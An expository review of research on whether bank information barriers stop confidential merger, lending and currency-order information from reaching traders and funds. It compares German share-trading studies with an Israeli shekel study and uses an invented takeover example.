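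The connected banks' profits came entirely from timing. Over the 60 days around the announcement, they paid less than other banks for the target's stock, and a bank one standard deviation closer saved about €0.67 a share. But when they bought on the same day as other banks, they paid the same price.

The advisers did not buy early, whichever side they were on. This agrees with the results of Lowry and colleagues for shares and conflicts with those of Bodnaruk and colleagues, whose American data end in 2003. Banks may have become more careful about their own accounts since then, or the German sample may contain too few advisers to reveal a difference. A regulator who looked only at the advisers' own trades in these German records would have found nothing, although other banks appear to have used the advisers' secrets. If the information went through the loan departments, it crossed two barriers,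 one between merger advice and lending at the adviser and another between lending and trading at the bank that bought.

### Who gains from a higher price

A difference between the buyer's and the target's advisers is odd if leaks are accidents. Both know about the bid, and a tip is worth the same to a trader whichever bank it comes from. The buyer's adviser usually knows first, because buyers start most takeovers, so it has more time to leak the secret by accident.

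A leak that raises the target's share price hurts the bidder and helps the target's shareholders. Suppose Halden's adviser tells a friendly bank about the bid, and that bank buys Orrin shares and pushes the price from $20 to $21. Halden now has to offer more, so the adviser has hurt its own client. If Orrin's adviser leaks the bid instead, its client's shareholders get a better price. The adviser gains too, because its fee normally rises with the value of the deal and the friendly bank can return the favour by inviting it into the next loan. Consistent with this, the early buying was strongest among banks that mattered most to the target adviser's own lending business.

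Bittner and colleagues tested whether early buying raises the takeover price. The premium was 4.2 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of extra buying by connected banks. The average premium was 17 per cent over the price 60 days before the announcement. On Orrin's $20 shares, the increase would be 84 cents each, so Halden would pay Orrin's shareholders an extra $84 million if there were 100 million shares. Buyers offset part of the early price rise by cutting the rest of their offer by about 0.4 to 0.6 points for each extra point, but the remainder stayed in the final price. Deals with heavier early buying were no more likely to fail.

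By the same study's rough calculation, the higher premium earned the target's adviser about €1.2 million in extra fees per deal. The connected German banks, which traded on the secret, gained the least, about €170,000 together. The target's shareholders gained by far the most, though they may have known nothing about the secret.

One weakness is that banks that made €170,000 between them can hardly have moved the price of a whole company by 4 per cent. Bittner and colleagues recognise this, and infer that other banks, including foreign ones outside their data, were trading on the same information. Some evidence supports this, since German banks that were linked to the adviser only through another bank also bought early. But something else could have caused both the early buying and the premium.

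The grid below sorts the findings on early buying of targets' shares by who traded and by which company the bank advised.

| Who traded | Bank advised the target | Bank advised the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank itself or its funds | Mooney: bought early. Lowry and colleagues and Bittner and colleagues: did not | Bodnaruk and colleagues: bought early. Bittner and colleagues: did not |
| The bank's brokerage clients | Tang: bought and profited. Griffin and colleagues: little sign | Tang and Griffin and colleagues: little or no sign |
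| Other banks it lends with | Bittner and colleagues: bought early | Bittner and colleagues: did not |

When a merger secret leaves the bank, early buying appears only if the bank advised the target. Tang and Jegadeesh found this pattern among American funds between 1998 and 2008. Bittner and colleagues, who studied a different kind of connection, found it among German banks between 2010 and 2016. Tang and Jegadeesh suggested that the target's adviser wants the price to rise and the buyer's adviser doesn't.

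The top row is harder to interpret. Buyers' advisers who bought for themselves, as Bodnaruk and colleagues report, also drove up the price their clients would pay. Tang and Jegadeesh reply that a bank trading for its own account keeps the whole profit and can limit how much it buys, while a bank that tips off customers earns only commissions and can't control what they do next. That is reasonable, but an incentive theory that predicts banks will keep secrets from outsiders and also trade on them can fit most results. The evidence for it comes mainly from the lower two rows.

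Bittner and colleagues therefore think that the target's advisers passed on the secret on purpose. The best alternative explanation is that more people know about the deal on the target's side. A company that wants a good price often has its adviser sound out several possible buyers, each of which may have its own bankers. Information would then spread from the target's adviser in the ordinary course of a sale, most easily to banks it already works with. Competition among the possible buyers would also raise the premium. Bittner and colleagues allowed for rival bids that appeared in their records, but this would not catch a company that looked at the target privately and dropped out.

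Early buying was greater where the trading bank mattered more to the adviser's lending business than where the adviser mattered more to the trading bank's. The private-auction explanation has some trouble with this modest difference, which looks more like an exchange of favours. Deliberate disclosure is probably the better of the two explanations, though nobody in this literature has seen a message in which an adviser passes on a deal. If advisers did disclose deals deliberately, the barrier inside the advising bank would not have helped, because the people passing on the secret were entitled to know it.

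## Did lenders' secrets reach traders?

A merger secret usually lasts a few months, but a bank that lends to a company keeps receiving its confidential information until the loan is repaid. German law requires banks to obtain financial information before they lend. Loan contracts commonly require the borrower to report material changes in its business, and a company planning a takeover often tells its main bank early because it will need the money. The evidence that some of this information reaches traders is stronger than the equivalent evidence for merger advice, largely because of a study of German banks by Haselmann and colleagues, last revised in July 2026.

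Germany suits such a study because its companies tend to stay with one main lender, its banks are still allowed to trade for their own profit, and its authorities keep detailed records of both lending and trading. The Bundesbank, the central bank, has a register of all but the smallest corporate loans. BaFin, the market regulator, collected the banks' reports of their securities trades. Supervisors had never combined these records. The Bundesbank did so for Haselmann and colleagues, who studied 47 banks and 618 listed companies from 2012 to 2017. They had 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, to compare with 39,994 corporate events such as profit warnings, dividends and takeovers.

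Haselmann and colleagues call a bank a company's relationship bank if, in the quarter before an event, it was the company's largest lender or supplied at least 25 per cent of its loans. By this definition, 28 of the 47 banks had a relationship with at least one company, and the five largest banks had 83 per cent of the relationships. The 25 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but the results change with it as we would expect if lenders' information reached traders. Counting every lender as a relationship bank reduced the effect on trading to less than a third of its size. Counting only banks that supplied at least half of a company's loans increased it by about half.

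### How often the banks were right

Haselmann and colleagues call a trade suspicious if the bank bought in the two weeks before good news and sold in the two weeks after it, or did the reverse around bad news. A bank that chose at random whether to buy or sell in each period would make a suspicious trade 25 per cent of the time. Across all banks and events the figure was 25.7 per cent, so professional traders could hardly predict even the direction in which a company's news would move its shares.

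When unscheduled news about earnings or dividends moved a company's share price by more than 2 per cent, a bank's lending relationship with that company raised the chance of a suspicious trade by 6.2 percentage points, to about 32 per cent.

A coin toss is not an ideal benchmark, because some traders routinely buy and sell in quick succession. A bank that always reversed its trades within a month would score 50 per cent with no information. Banks that traded around the same large surprises without a relationship are a better comparison, and they scored 25.8 per cent. A simpler measure that counts only trades before the news also avoids the problem. Banks without a relationship were on the right side before the news 49.7 per cent of the time, and relationship banks 9.2 points more often.

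If a tip always put a bank on the right side and the bank otherwise guessed, it would have needed tips for only about 18 per cent of the events it traded on to get this result. If the tips were less reliable, there must have been more of them. But the figures are compatible with barriers that stopped most of the information they were meant to stop.

The trades were also small. Relationship banks bought more shares before good surprises than before bad ones, but the difference averaged about 0.003% of the company's shares, after allowing for what other banks did. If Orrin, the takeover target in the invented example, had 100 million shares, this would be about 3,000 of them, worth $60,000. The average includes the many events when the bank didn't trade beforehand. The banks did most of the buying in the last two weeks before the news and reversed it within about a month.

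The banks' customers don't seem to have benefited. Haselmann and colleagues found no significant pattern in the trades that relationship banks carried out for clients. They also found none in options, though fewer than a fifth of the companies had options.

### What the advantage was worth

Haselmann and colleagues measured profits by adding up the daily gains and losses on each bank's positions, as a trading desk does, for 33 banks from 2014 to 2017. The banks made about €400,000 more per quarter on the shares of each company they had a relationship with than on other companies' shares. A relationship bank had 11 such companies on average, so its extra profit was about €4.4 million a quarter. The banks lost money on average on the shares of other companies.

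When Haselmann and colleagues compared the same bank and the same company at different times, the estimated extra profit doubled to about €800,000. This estimate is more interesting because it accounts for a bank's lasting expertise in a particular company, but it is very imprecise and not statistically significant.

Early buying before surprises can explain only a small part of even the lower figure of €400,000. The average company in the sample was worth €2.2 billion, so 0.3 basis points of its shares cost about €66,000. A typical large surprise moved the price by 6.5 per cent, which would earn about €4,300 on that stake, and the average company had roughly one such unscheduled announcement a year. Relationship banks may lend mostly to larger companies, and the 0.3 figure was calculated with the most extreme trades capped, but these points are unlikely to close so large a gap. Most of the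 €400,000 must have come from other trading. Haselmann and colleagues reasonably argue that private knowledge is also useful outside the weeks around an announcement. The evidence that secrets reached the trading desk is still much stronger than any estimate of what the banks earned from them.

In a first rough comparison, the German banks' holdings in borrowers beat their other holdings by 4.5 to 6.1 per cent a year. *Institutional stock trading on loan market information* (Ivashina and Sun, 2011) had already found a similar advantage among investment managers that held both loans and shares. Managers who had taken part in renegotiating a company's loan, and so had seen its private reports, outperformed other managers by about 5.4 per cent a year when they then traded its shares. This confirms that lenders' information is valuable to a share trader, but it is weaker evidence about barriers,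 since one manager may have handled both the loan and the shares.

### Whether expertise explains it

To account for industry expertise, Haselmann and colleagues compared each bank's trades in its borrowers with its trades in other companies in the same industry. They also found a much weaker effect for scheduled earnings announcements that moved the price just as far, the opposite of what skill would produce.

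The next comparison is between the periods during and after the loan. While a bank was a company's main lender, the gap between its buying before good surprises and before bad ones was 0.27 basis points. After the relationship ended, the gap was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this drop if lenders' information leaked to traders. But the later estimate is rough, with a margin of error that reaches up to about 0.27, so on its own it can't rule out that the advantage persisted.

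The timing of the banks' advantage also suggests that lenders' information reached traders. The advantage was largest just after a company borrowed more, which requires it to open its books again. In the quarter after a new loan raised a bank's share of a company's borrowing by at least 10 percentage points, the advantage was 0.85 basis points, against 0.24 in other quarters for the same bank and company. When Haselmann and colleagues used a looser definition that counted new loans as small as €2 million, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. That would be expected if small loans involve less disclosure, but it means the result depends on which loans are counted.

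The most persuasive test uses events, such as a merger, a joint venture or a lawsuit, that involved both a borrower and a second company to which the bank did not lend. Around these events, the borrower's relationship banks were about 20 percentage points more likely than other banks to make a suspicious trade in the second company's shares. The figure rose to 31 points when Haselmann and colleagues left out days on which the second company had other news. The banks had no advantage around the second company's events that did not involve the borrower.

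The sample of joint events is small, with 742 cases of a bank trading around one, and about three-quarters of the events were mergers. The joint-event test also can't rule out another kind of expertise. A trader who has followed a borrower for years might be good at guessing which rival it will buy, and this skill would show up only in events involving the borrower. But the skill would last after the borrower repaid its loan, and the comparison over time shows no sign that it did.

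Another possibility is that a loan brings other business with it. A company might ask its main lender to make a market in its shares, and that trading would start and stop with the lending relationship. Haselmann and colleagues counted market-making together with proprietary trading because the two are hard to distinguish. But the pattern was absent from the trades that banks had labelled as market-making, and came from those they said they had made for themselves.

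Private information explains these results better than expertise does.

### How a trading limit can give away a secret

The loan register and trading records don't show how the information reached traders. Loan officers could have told traders directly, and some banks hold meetings that staff from both sides attend. Haselmann and colleagues also suspect that information passed through trading limits, which would not require a tip.

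The international Basel III standards on bank safety, and the German rules that implement them, require a single risk-management function for the entire bank, so risk managers see both the lending and trading sides. They may not pass on what they learn from the lending side, but they must set the trading desk's limits.

Suppose Orrin has a loan from a bank whose trading desk owns 400,000 Orrin shares, at $20 each. The steps might be as follows:

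1. Orrin's finance director tells the loan officer that a product recall will halve this year's profit. Orrin hasn't yet told its shareholders.
2. The loan officer does what the job requires and raises the estimated probability that Orrin will default.
3. The new estimate enters the bank's risk system, which now shows too much exposure to Orrin. The bank can't call in the loan, so the shares are the only part it can cut quickly.
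4. Risk managers reduce the desk's limit for Orrin from 500,000 shares to 100,000, without giving a reason.
5. The desk sells 300,000 shares. A week later Orrin publishes a profit warning, the price falls to $18, and the bank has avoided a loss of $600,000.

The bank has traded on inside information even though nobody in this story has broken a confidence. The trader may also work out what happened, because a sudden cut in the limit for Orrin alone, in a calm market with no public news about the company, suggests that someone at the bank knows something bad. The trader could then sell the remaining 100,000 shares, or bet elsewhere on a fall in the price. The risk managers could avoid this by leaving the limit alone until the news came out, but then the bank would carry a risk that the safety rules require it to reduce. Executives above the wall can face a similar conflict.

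Haselmann and colleagues had no data on limits, so they looked for trades that limits might have forced. They worked out what each bank held 15 days before a large surprise. Before bad news, relationship banks that owned the borrower's shares sold 0.25 basis points more than other banks that owned them. Relationship banks with no shares did not measurably bet against the company. Before good news, the heaviest buyers were relationship banks that had bet on a fall, which bought 0.81 basis points more than other banks that had made the same bet.

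This is roughly what would happen if risk managers were acting on the loan department's information, and the bad-news half fits especially well. A trader tipped off about a coming profit warning could have bet on a fall even if the bank owned no shares. But that means borrowing shares, which costs money and may attract notice, so a tipped trader might also have simply sold shares the bank already had.

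The risk-management route doesn't explain one finding well. Relationship banks that already owned a borrower's shares bought 0.16 basis points more of them before good news than other owners did. A lower default estimate might let a trading desk buy more shares, but it wouldn't give the desk a reason to. Some direct tipping therefore seems likely, at least before good news.

An older study, Massa and Rehman's *Information flows within financial conglomerates* (2008), also suggests that information passed through conversation. It looked at mutual funds that belonged to the same group as a bank. After the bank lent to a company, its sister funds raised their stakes in that company far more than outside funds did. Their holdings in borrowers beat comparable shares by up to 1.6 per cent a month. This happened mainly when the fund managers worked close to the lending bank, which fits conversation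 better than a change in a trading limit, since a trading limit doesn't depend on distance. The fund families that did it most were young, small and performing poorly, so they had the most to gain from a tip. Massa and Rehman concluded that the information travelled through informal channels such as personal acquaintance.

In 2013, German lawmakers passed the Bank Separation Act to put more distance between lending and trading. It required banks with very large trading businesses to move their proprietary trading into a separate subsidiary by July 2016. Haselmann and colleagues report that the signs of informed trading were similar before and after the Act. They give no figures for this finding, which appears in a footnote, and their data end in 2017, so they could have missed a modest improvement. The Act was also mild. It exempted trades that hedge a bank's other risks, and the banks' proprietary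 trading in the sample companies came to €636 billion in 2017, less than the €788 billion of 2015 but more than in any year from 2012 to 2014. Most importantly for the suspected route, the Act left risk management centralised, so a trading desk that moved to a separate subsidiary could still receive its limits from the people who saw the loans.

### Signs of concealment

Haselmann and colleagues think the banks were trying to avoid the regulator's attention, because they made many small trades and the effect was missing for news that moved the price by more than 10 per cent. The banks would have had no need to hide innocent trades.

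The next table shows their estimates for unscheduled news, by the size of the price move. It converts them into numbers of shares for a company with 100 million shares, like Orrin.

| Price move on the news | Extra buying before good news compared with bad news | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 per cent | 300 shares | ± 2,400 |
| 2 to 6 per cent | 3,400 shares | ± 2,300 |
| 6 to 10 per cent | 4,000 shares | ± 2,700 |
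| Over 10 per cent | 300 shares | ± 2,200 |

The drop at 10 per cent is striking, but the margins of error are wide. If we treat the rows as independent, the gap between the last two is only a little larger than chance would often produce. The effect might also vanish because a control room is most likely to notice the biggest secrets and restrict trading in those companies, in which case the barrier worked where it mattered most. Some very large news, such as the discovery of a fraud, may also surprise the lender as much as everyone else.

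The small trades are ambiguous too. Anyone who thinks a share is about to rise will buy it in small lots, because a big order pushes up the price. But the habit came and went with the loan. Haselmann and colleagues compared the same bank's trades in the same company at different times. When the bank was the main lender, its suspicious trades coincided with an unusually large number of separate orders, even after allowing for the total amount it bought. This suggests that the traders thought they had information worth protecting, but it doesn't show whether they were hiding it from BaFin or from the market. James Barth, a finance professor at Auburn University, wrote in ProMarket that supervisors may be less concerned about modest gains, so the traders may have had little reason to hide from them.

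Other traders seem to have suspected that lenders knew more than they did. Traders know who they are dealing with in a private, over-the-counter deal, but not on an exchange. Haselmann and colleagues compared relationship banks' prices with those another bank had got for the same share, typically 12 seconds earlier. The relationship banks' prices were about one cent a share worse in private deals than on an exchange, which is a little over a fifth of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. The counterparties apparently charged extra for the risk of trading with a better-informed bank. Before unexpectedly good news, the relationship banks did more of their buying on exchanges.

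### Credit default swaps

Lenders have a stronger motive to use their private information when trading credit default swaps. A bank that worries a borrower will default can buy a swap and pass the loss to the seller. Trade bodies told banks in 2005 not to use private information about clients in this market, when large bond investors were complaining that banks did so.

Acharya and Johnson (2007), in *Insider trading in credit derivatives*, tested the complaint with daily swap prices for American companies from 2001 to 2004. Share prices should reflect whatever the public knows, so if swap prices move first, somebody in the swap market probably knows more. Swap prices did move first, but only for bad news, and their lead was greater for companies that borrowed from more banks. Both results are consistent with lenders buying protection when a borrower privately reports trouble. But the data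 were quoted prices, which don't show who traded, so the link to lenders is an inference.

*Information Chasing or Adverse Selection* (Bilan, Ongena and Pancaro, 2023) used European records from 2018 and 2019 that name both parties to each swap, which the earlier study lacked. After a bank bought protection on a company, the price of protection on that company tended to rise, which supports Acharya and Johnson's reading. Surprisingly, dealers charged banks less than they charged other investors, by about €50,000 on a standard five-year contract covering €5 million of debt. Banks that had lent to the company got a discount too. Bilan and colleagues think the dealers gave these discounts to get information. A dealer who sells protection to a lender learns that the lender is worried, and can charge the next customer more.

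Lenders paid more for shares in Germany and less for swaps, but in both markets the other traders behaved as though lending banks knew something. The difference probably arises because a swap dealer expects to trade the same contract again within days and can use the knowledge, while an ordinary counterparty in a share deal may just lose.

However, swap trading is weaker evidence of a failed barrier than the German share trades. The bank may have bought the swap to protect its own loan, and the people who manage the loan book may already know the borrower's secrets. If they trade on those secrets, they may break the rules even if no information reached the proprietary trading desk.

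### Analysts at lending banks

Research analysts also work on the public side, and their forecasts leave a record much as trades do. Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, compared analysts' profit forecasts before and after their own bank lent to the company. According to Olin Business School (2011), the sample covered 16 large banks from 1994 to 2007. After the loan, the analysts' errors shrank by about 17 per cent of the average error, relative to their forecasts for other companies and to other analysts' forecasts for the same company.

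The improvement appeared only when the bank had arranged the loan, not when it had merely contributed money and so dealt less closely with the borrower. It was also concentrated among risky borrowers and companies with bad news to come, which lenders watch most closely. General skill can't easily explain this pattern, but better access to the company might. Its managers may take more trouble over an analyst whose bank has just arranged their loan, so the analyst could have learned more from them without anyone at the bank passing on the lenders' information.

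*Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, also found that analysts' profit forecasts became more accurate than their rivals' only after their bank had lent to the company. But the same analysts' buy and sell recommendations were too optimistic both before and after the loan. If the analysts received the lender's information, investors who followed their recommendations benefited little from it.

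Customers of bank-owned funds did not generally profit either. Swedroe reports in *Conflicts Of Interest In Banks* that Ferreira, Matos and Pires found these funds lagging behind other funds. This may be compatible with the gains that Massa and Rehman measured, because a fund can do well on its bank's borrowers and badly on everything else, or buy some borrowers' shares as a favour to the bank. The lag was smaller among funds based in the United States, where banks must have barriers, and it was unrelated there to the funds' conflicts of interest with the lending side. American funds also face more competition and stricter disclosure rules, so the barriers may explain only part of the difference.

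Shares, swaps and analysts' forecasts all depend on how a single company is doing, and a lender's file contains a lot of information about that. Evidence from the currency market conflicts with these findings.

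## A market where the barriers appear to have held

Currency dealers also learn their customers' secrets, though these are seldom about a company. When a pension fund orders $300 million worth of Israeli shekels, the dealer knows before the rest of the market that the order is about to push the shekel up. Many currency dealers belong to banks that also own investment funds, and a fund that bought shekels first would make money. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, looked for signs that dealers tip off their own banks' funds and found none. The main results below come from the paper's May 2025 revision. According to Nathan (2026), the *Journal of Financial Economics* accepted the paper in September 2026.

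The Bank of Israel, the country's central bank, collects reports of nearly every trade between the shekel and another currency, including the names of both parties. Lee and colleagues studied 21 million of these trades from January 2019 to March 2024, involving 46 banking conglomerates (financial groups that include a deposit-taking bank) and about 7,700 funds. In the 2024 version of their paper, about 1,100 of the funds belonged to a larger group. Lee and colleagues worked out who owned whom from American regulators' records and company names, and for the rest they used ChatGPT and checked its answers by hand.

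Israeli law bars Israeli groups from owning both a dealer and an investment firm, so this study covers the barriers of foreign banks, which maintain them mainly to satisfy foreign regulators. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage because the banks report their trades to the Bank of Israel, which is not the authority that would punish them for a leak, so they have less reason to falsify the records.

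The barriers separate a bank's dealers from its funds, but they don't separate its funds from each other. In more than five years, dealers and their own banks' funds traded with each other four times, for a total of $5.51. The dealers traded about $2.8 billion a day with other funds.

### How the test works

Lee and colleagues first pick out the days on which a dealer made a trade in the top 0.1 per cent of all its trades by size. They reason that traders deal in larger amounts when they know something valuable, so a tip would be worth most on these days. As a check, they repeated the test with small and medium-sized trades, and other firms didn't react to those.

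They then add up how much each fund traded on the day of the large trade and on the five trading days before and after it. They count buying and selling alike, because a fund that learns something useful will trade more, whether it buys or sells. They measure the change in standard deviations of that fund's normal trading. For a fund with a standard deviation of $5 million, an increase of one standard deviation means an extra $5 million of trading.

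Funds also trade more when there is news, and a large trade can disturb the whole market. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract the change at unrelated funds, which are outside the dealer's bank and never trade with the dealer. These funds face the same news and disturbance, but the dealer has no reason to tip them off.

The dealer and its bank's funds might also share a source of information, such as a research subscription. Lee and colleagues argue that the funds would then sometimes act first, so their trading would start to rise before the day of the dealer's large trade. They found no such rise.

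They made the same comparison for three kinds of fund:

| Funds compared with unrelated funds | Barrier | Extra trading on the day, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Funds owned by the dealer's bank | Yes | −0.02 (standard error 0.04) |
| Client funds, which often trade with the dealer but did not do so on that day or the next five | None | +1.9 |
| Sister funds, around a large trade by another fund in the same group | None | +1.7 |

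For the fund in the example, these figures would mean $100,000 less trading if the dealer's bank owned it, $9.5 million more if it was a client and $8.5 million more if it was a sister fund.

### Why the zero means something

The study's finding of no leak is informative because its test could have detected one. Dealers are known to share information with the funds they serve, and the test found a large reaction among those client funds even though it left out any that were trading with the dealer at the time. Allowing for the margin of error, the reaction of the bank's own funds could have been as high as 0.06 standard deviations, about 3 per cent of the clients' reaction.

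The sister funds also help test whether firms with the same owner share information at all, since the barrier has nothing to stop if they don't. The strong reaction among sister funds suggests that they do share when nothing prevents it.

The evidence from sister funds is the weaker of the two. A fund group may have one desk that places orders for all its funds, and two funds that track the same index of Israeli shares will need shekels on the same day. Their trading would rise together without anyone passing on a secret. Lee and colleagues addressed one form of this problem by separating sister funds that used the same outside dealers from those that didn't. In the 2024 version of the paper, the reaction was 3.15 standard deviations in the first group and 1.80 in the second, so shared dealers evidently inflate the figure. Lee and colleagues relied on the lower figure, but separating funds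 by dealer doesn't account for a shared manager or a shared index.

Some of what looks like a successful barrier may also be a lack of motive, because a dealer may have little reason to tip off its own bank's funds. A client can reward the dealer with more business, but a fund in the same bank can't, since it hardly ever trades with the dealer. The Investment Company Act of 1940 largely forbids American mutual funds to trade with affiliated dealers, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. If the bank's fund does well, most of the gain goes to the fund's investors and the bank earns only a slightly larger fee.

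That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Massa and Rehman found bank-owned funds profiting from confidential information about their sister bank's borrowers, and Mooney found such funds buying ahead of the bank's own merger deals. Those funds had the same kind of owner, and their investors also kept most of the profit, yet information seems to have reached them.

### Leaks to favoured customers

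The client funds' reaction is evidence of another kind of leak, from the bank to the customers it most wants to please. A barrier between a dealer and its bank's own funds does not stop this leak, because the dealer is entitled to know about the trade and the client is outside the bank.

Share brokers do something similar. *Tipping* (Irvine, Lipson and Puckett, 2007) studied what large investors did just before a broker's analyst first recommended a company's shares. A new "buy" recommendation usually raises the share price, so investors can profit from knowing about it in advance. The investors began buying unusually heavily about five days before publication. They bought more when the report was going to say "strong buy", and the amount also depended on the analyst and broker behind it. These patterns are hard to explain unless some of the investors knew what was coming. Those who bought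 early made money.

In that case the broker gave away its own work, whereas *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* (Barbon, Di Maggio, Franzoni and Landier, 2019) found brokers giving away confidential information about a customer's trades. It looked at distressed funds that had to sell large holdings quickly. The broker handling such a sale knows that the price will fall for a while and then recover. The broker's other clients tended to sell alongside the distressed fund and buy back later at the lower price. They made about 0.25 per cent over ten days, and the fund's selling costs rose by about 40 per cent.

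Private information from a bank's lending business may also reach clients outside the bank. Kumar, Mullally, Ray and Tang (2020), in *Prime (Information) Brokerage*, studied hedge funds that use a bank as their main broker. When the bank was about to announce a loan to a company, these funds made unusually large and profitable trades in the company's shares. Haselmann and colleagues found no such trading among the customers of German banks, so the pattern may depend on how much the bank values the fund's business.

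Customers can reward this help by means other than commissions. Golez, Rizzo and Zambrana, in *Friendly Investing and Information Sharing in the Asset Management Industry*, asked whether mutual funds do favours for financial groups to get privileged information. They found that funds hold more than the usual number of shares in the groups whose brokers they use.

Dealers routinely talk to clients about market conditions, and a remark that there are big buyers around today may be harmless. It becomes a leak when the client can work out whose order it is or when it will come. Lee and colleagues measured how clients traded, not what dealers told them, so their figure of 1.9 may reflect both harmless remarks and leaks. Some economists also think sharing can do good. Using a model of US Treasury auctions, Boyarchenko, Lucca and Veldkamp (2021) estimated that the government would raise more money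 if dealers shared information about clients' bids than if barriers prevented it.

The 1.9 may also partly reflect shared news. Currency markets absorb news within minutes, so if a dealer and its clients read the same bulletin in the morning, both would probably trade that day. Trading would not rise on the days before, so the warning sign that Lee and colleagues looked for would be absent. Daily totals can't distinguish this from a tip. If shared news explained the entire reaction, the study would have no proof that it can detect tips, but the other studies of brokers make that explanation unlikely.

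### How far to trust the zero

The estimates changed substantially between drafts. In the 2024 version, the client funds' reaction was 0.76 standard deviations, less than half the later figure. The estimate for the bank's own funds was much less precise, and could rule out only a reaction above 0.53. A leak to the bank's own funds could therefore have been 70 per cent as large as the leak to clients and gone undetected. By May 2025 that share had fallen to 3 per cent. The later figures are strong evidence against a leak, while the earlier ones alone provide rather little.

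The estimated reaction of sister funds hardly changed, from 1.80 to 1.7. But sister funds reacted more than twice as strongly as clients in the 2024 version, and slightly less strongly than clients in the 2025 version. Lee and colleagues had presented the intense sharing between sister funds as a main finding. When a result for the same market changes this much, its size probably depends on the researchers' choices, such as which funds count as clients. The finding that the bank's own funds didn't react was the same in both versions, and it deserves more confidence than the size of any estimate.

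The 2024 version also ran the test in reverse, starting from a fund's large trade and looking for a reaction among dealers. Dealers who regularly served the fund traded 0.18 standard deviations more. The fund's affiliated dealer showed no reaction, and the estimate ruled out one above 0.08 standard deviations. Lee and colleagues also found no leak when they split the funds and dealers by size and speciality, or when they looked separately at the start of the Covid pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. The October 2023 result is reassuring, since knowing who was selling shekels that month would have been very valuable.

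An average of zero doesn't rule out a few tips. If a tipped fund reacts as strongly as the average client fund, the upper limit of 0.06 allows for tips in about 3 per cent of cases. Leaks at that rate could do real harm, especially if the few secrets that got out were the bank's most valuable. However, rare tips wouldn't explain the disagreement with Haselmann and colleagues, because the German banks in that study would have needed tips for about 18 per cent of the events they traded on. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, but leaks that common should have shown up in the average.

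A study based on trades does have the advantage that it doesn't depend on how a tip was passed on. *Turning a blind eye* (Peluso, 2020), an anthropological study of large investment banks in New York, describes bankers who pass information across barriers through gestures and other unspoken signals, which are not illegal in themselves. Phone recordings and email searches would miss these signals, but if a fund traded on one, the shekel data would still include the trade.

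The study could have missed other kinds of leak. A fund that cancelled a planned sale of shekels because of a tip would trade less, not more. Lee and colleagues left out currency options because there were too few of them, though options are where Lowry and colleagues found merger advisers trading. A fund could also use a tip to trade Israeli shares. The study measured how much the funds traded, not whether they made money.

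The biggest limit of this evidence is the kind of secret involved. If a dollar buys 3.60 shekels and a large order will shortly push that down to 3.58, a fund that puts $10 million into shekels beforehand will make about $56,000, before costs. If the fund instead buys $10 million of Orrin shares at $20, before Halden's bid takes them to $26, it will make $3 million. The shekel secret also loses its value within days, while a merger secret can last for months, which gives people more time to let it slip. A bank whose barrier keeps currency orders secret might therefore still leak news of a merger.

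This argument is weakened by the strong reaction of client funds to the currency secrets, which suggests the secrets were worth something. The bank's own funds could have earned the same half per cent but, as far as the records show, didn't try.

### Whether enforcement began in 2018

Lee and colleagues found working barriers, but most earlier researchers had found leaks. In the 2025 version of their paper, they attribute the difference to American regulators, who began enforcing the barriers in 2018, a year before the data start. In the 2024 version, they explained the difference from the German result by noting that regulators were still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act between 2012 and 2017. In both versions they argue that the rules became tougher, but they give different accounts of how and when.

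The SEC was enforcing the rules on barriers before 2018, so the claim that enforcement began that year is wrong as it stands. The legal duty to maintain barriers dates from 1988. The SEC fined Morgan Stanley $10 million over inadequate barriers in 2006 and charged Chanin Capital with breaching the duty in 2008. In October 2012 the law firm Shearman & Sterling advised its clients that the SEC had in recent years "brought significant enforcement cases and imposed substantial fines" over barriers. Law firms sell advice on enforcement and so have some interest in making it sound frightening, but the cases were real.

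A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Regulators may have brought more cases after 2018 or demanded more from banks, and banks may have responded. The dates of the research are consistent with this. According to Lee and colleagues, the studies that found leaks before the post-crisis rules used no data later than 2013. The data in the two German studies that found leaks end in 2017 (Haselmann and colleagues) and 2016 (Bittner and colleagues). But the shekel data begin in 2019, so they can't show a change in 2018 or at any other date, and they would look the same if currency barriers had always worked.

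It is also unclear why SEC enforcement would improve currency dealing in particular. Lee and colleagues reason that the SEC's reach extends to everything done by a conglomerate that is active in the United States, as all of those in their sample are. But the duty to maintain barriers only covers misuse of information that would violate securities law, and a plain exchange of dollars for shekels isn't a securities trade. The improvement would have to be a by-product of barriers meant for securities, since a fund manager who isn't allowed to phone the dealing floor about shares probably can't phone it about currencies either.

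Banks also had an earlier reason to clean up their currency desks. In November 2014, American, British and Swiss regulators fined six banks about $4.3 billion for misconduct in the currency market, much of which involved dealers at rival banks sharing information about customers' orders in chat rooms. After that, a dealer tempted to pass on such information had good reason to think that somebody was reading the messages. This might explain why currency desks were clean, even without any change in 2018.

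Some leaks also continued after 2018. In 2024 Morgan Stanley agreed to pay about $249 million over one such case. Between 2018 and 2021, its staff had told favoured investors about customers' planned block sales of shares. The information went mainly to customers, and the shekel study also found information moving freely to customers.

### Why the German and shekel results differ

The German and shekel studies differ in almost every way that might matter.

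| | Haselmann and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012–2017 | 2019–2024 |
| Market | Shares of listed companies | The shekel against other currencies |
| Secret | A borrower's coming news | A large trade, or the reason for it |
| Who could use it | The bank's own trading desk | The bank's investment funds |
| Who would keep the profit | The bank | Mostly the funds' investors |
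| Who saw both sides | Risk managers who set the desk's limits | Probably only senior executives |

The last two rows have had less attention than the first, and they may matter more. In the German banks, the trading desk and the loan department shared a balance sheet, so anything the desk earned from a borrower's secret was the bank's own profit. They also shared risk managers, whose trading limits can reveal such secrets. A bank has much less reason to manage the risks of its dealers and its funds together, because losses in the funds fall on outside investors. Information therefore probably couldn't pass through trading limits in the shekel market, but this is a plausible guess, since neither study had data on limits.

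Differences in method may also explain why the findings differ. Lee and colleagues hint at this when they describe their design as better at isolating what one firm tells another. They have a point about some of the older studies, which compared a bank's holdings in clients with its other holdings. The argument is weaker against Haselmann and colleagues, because a shared data source or general skill would not easily explain their joint-event results.

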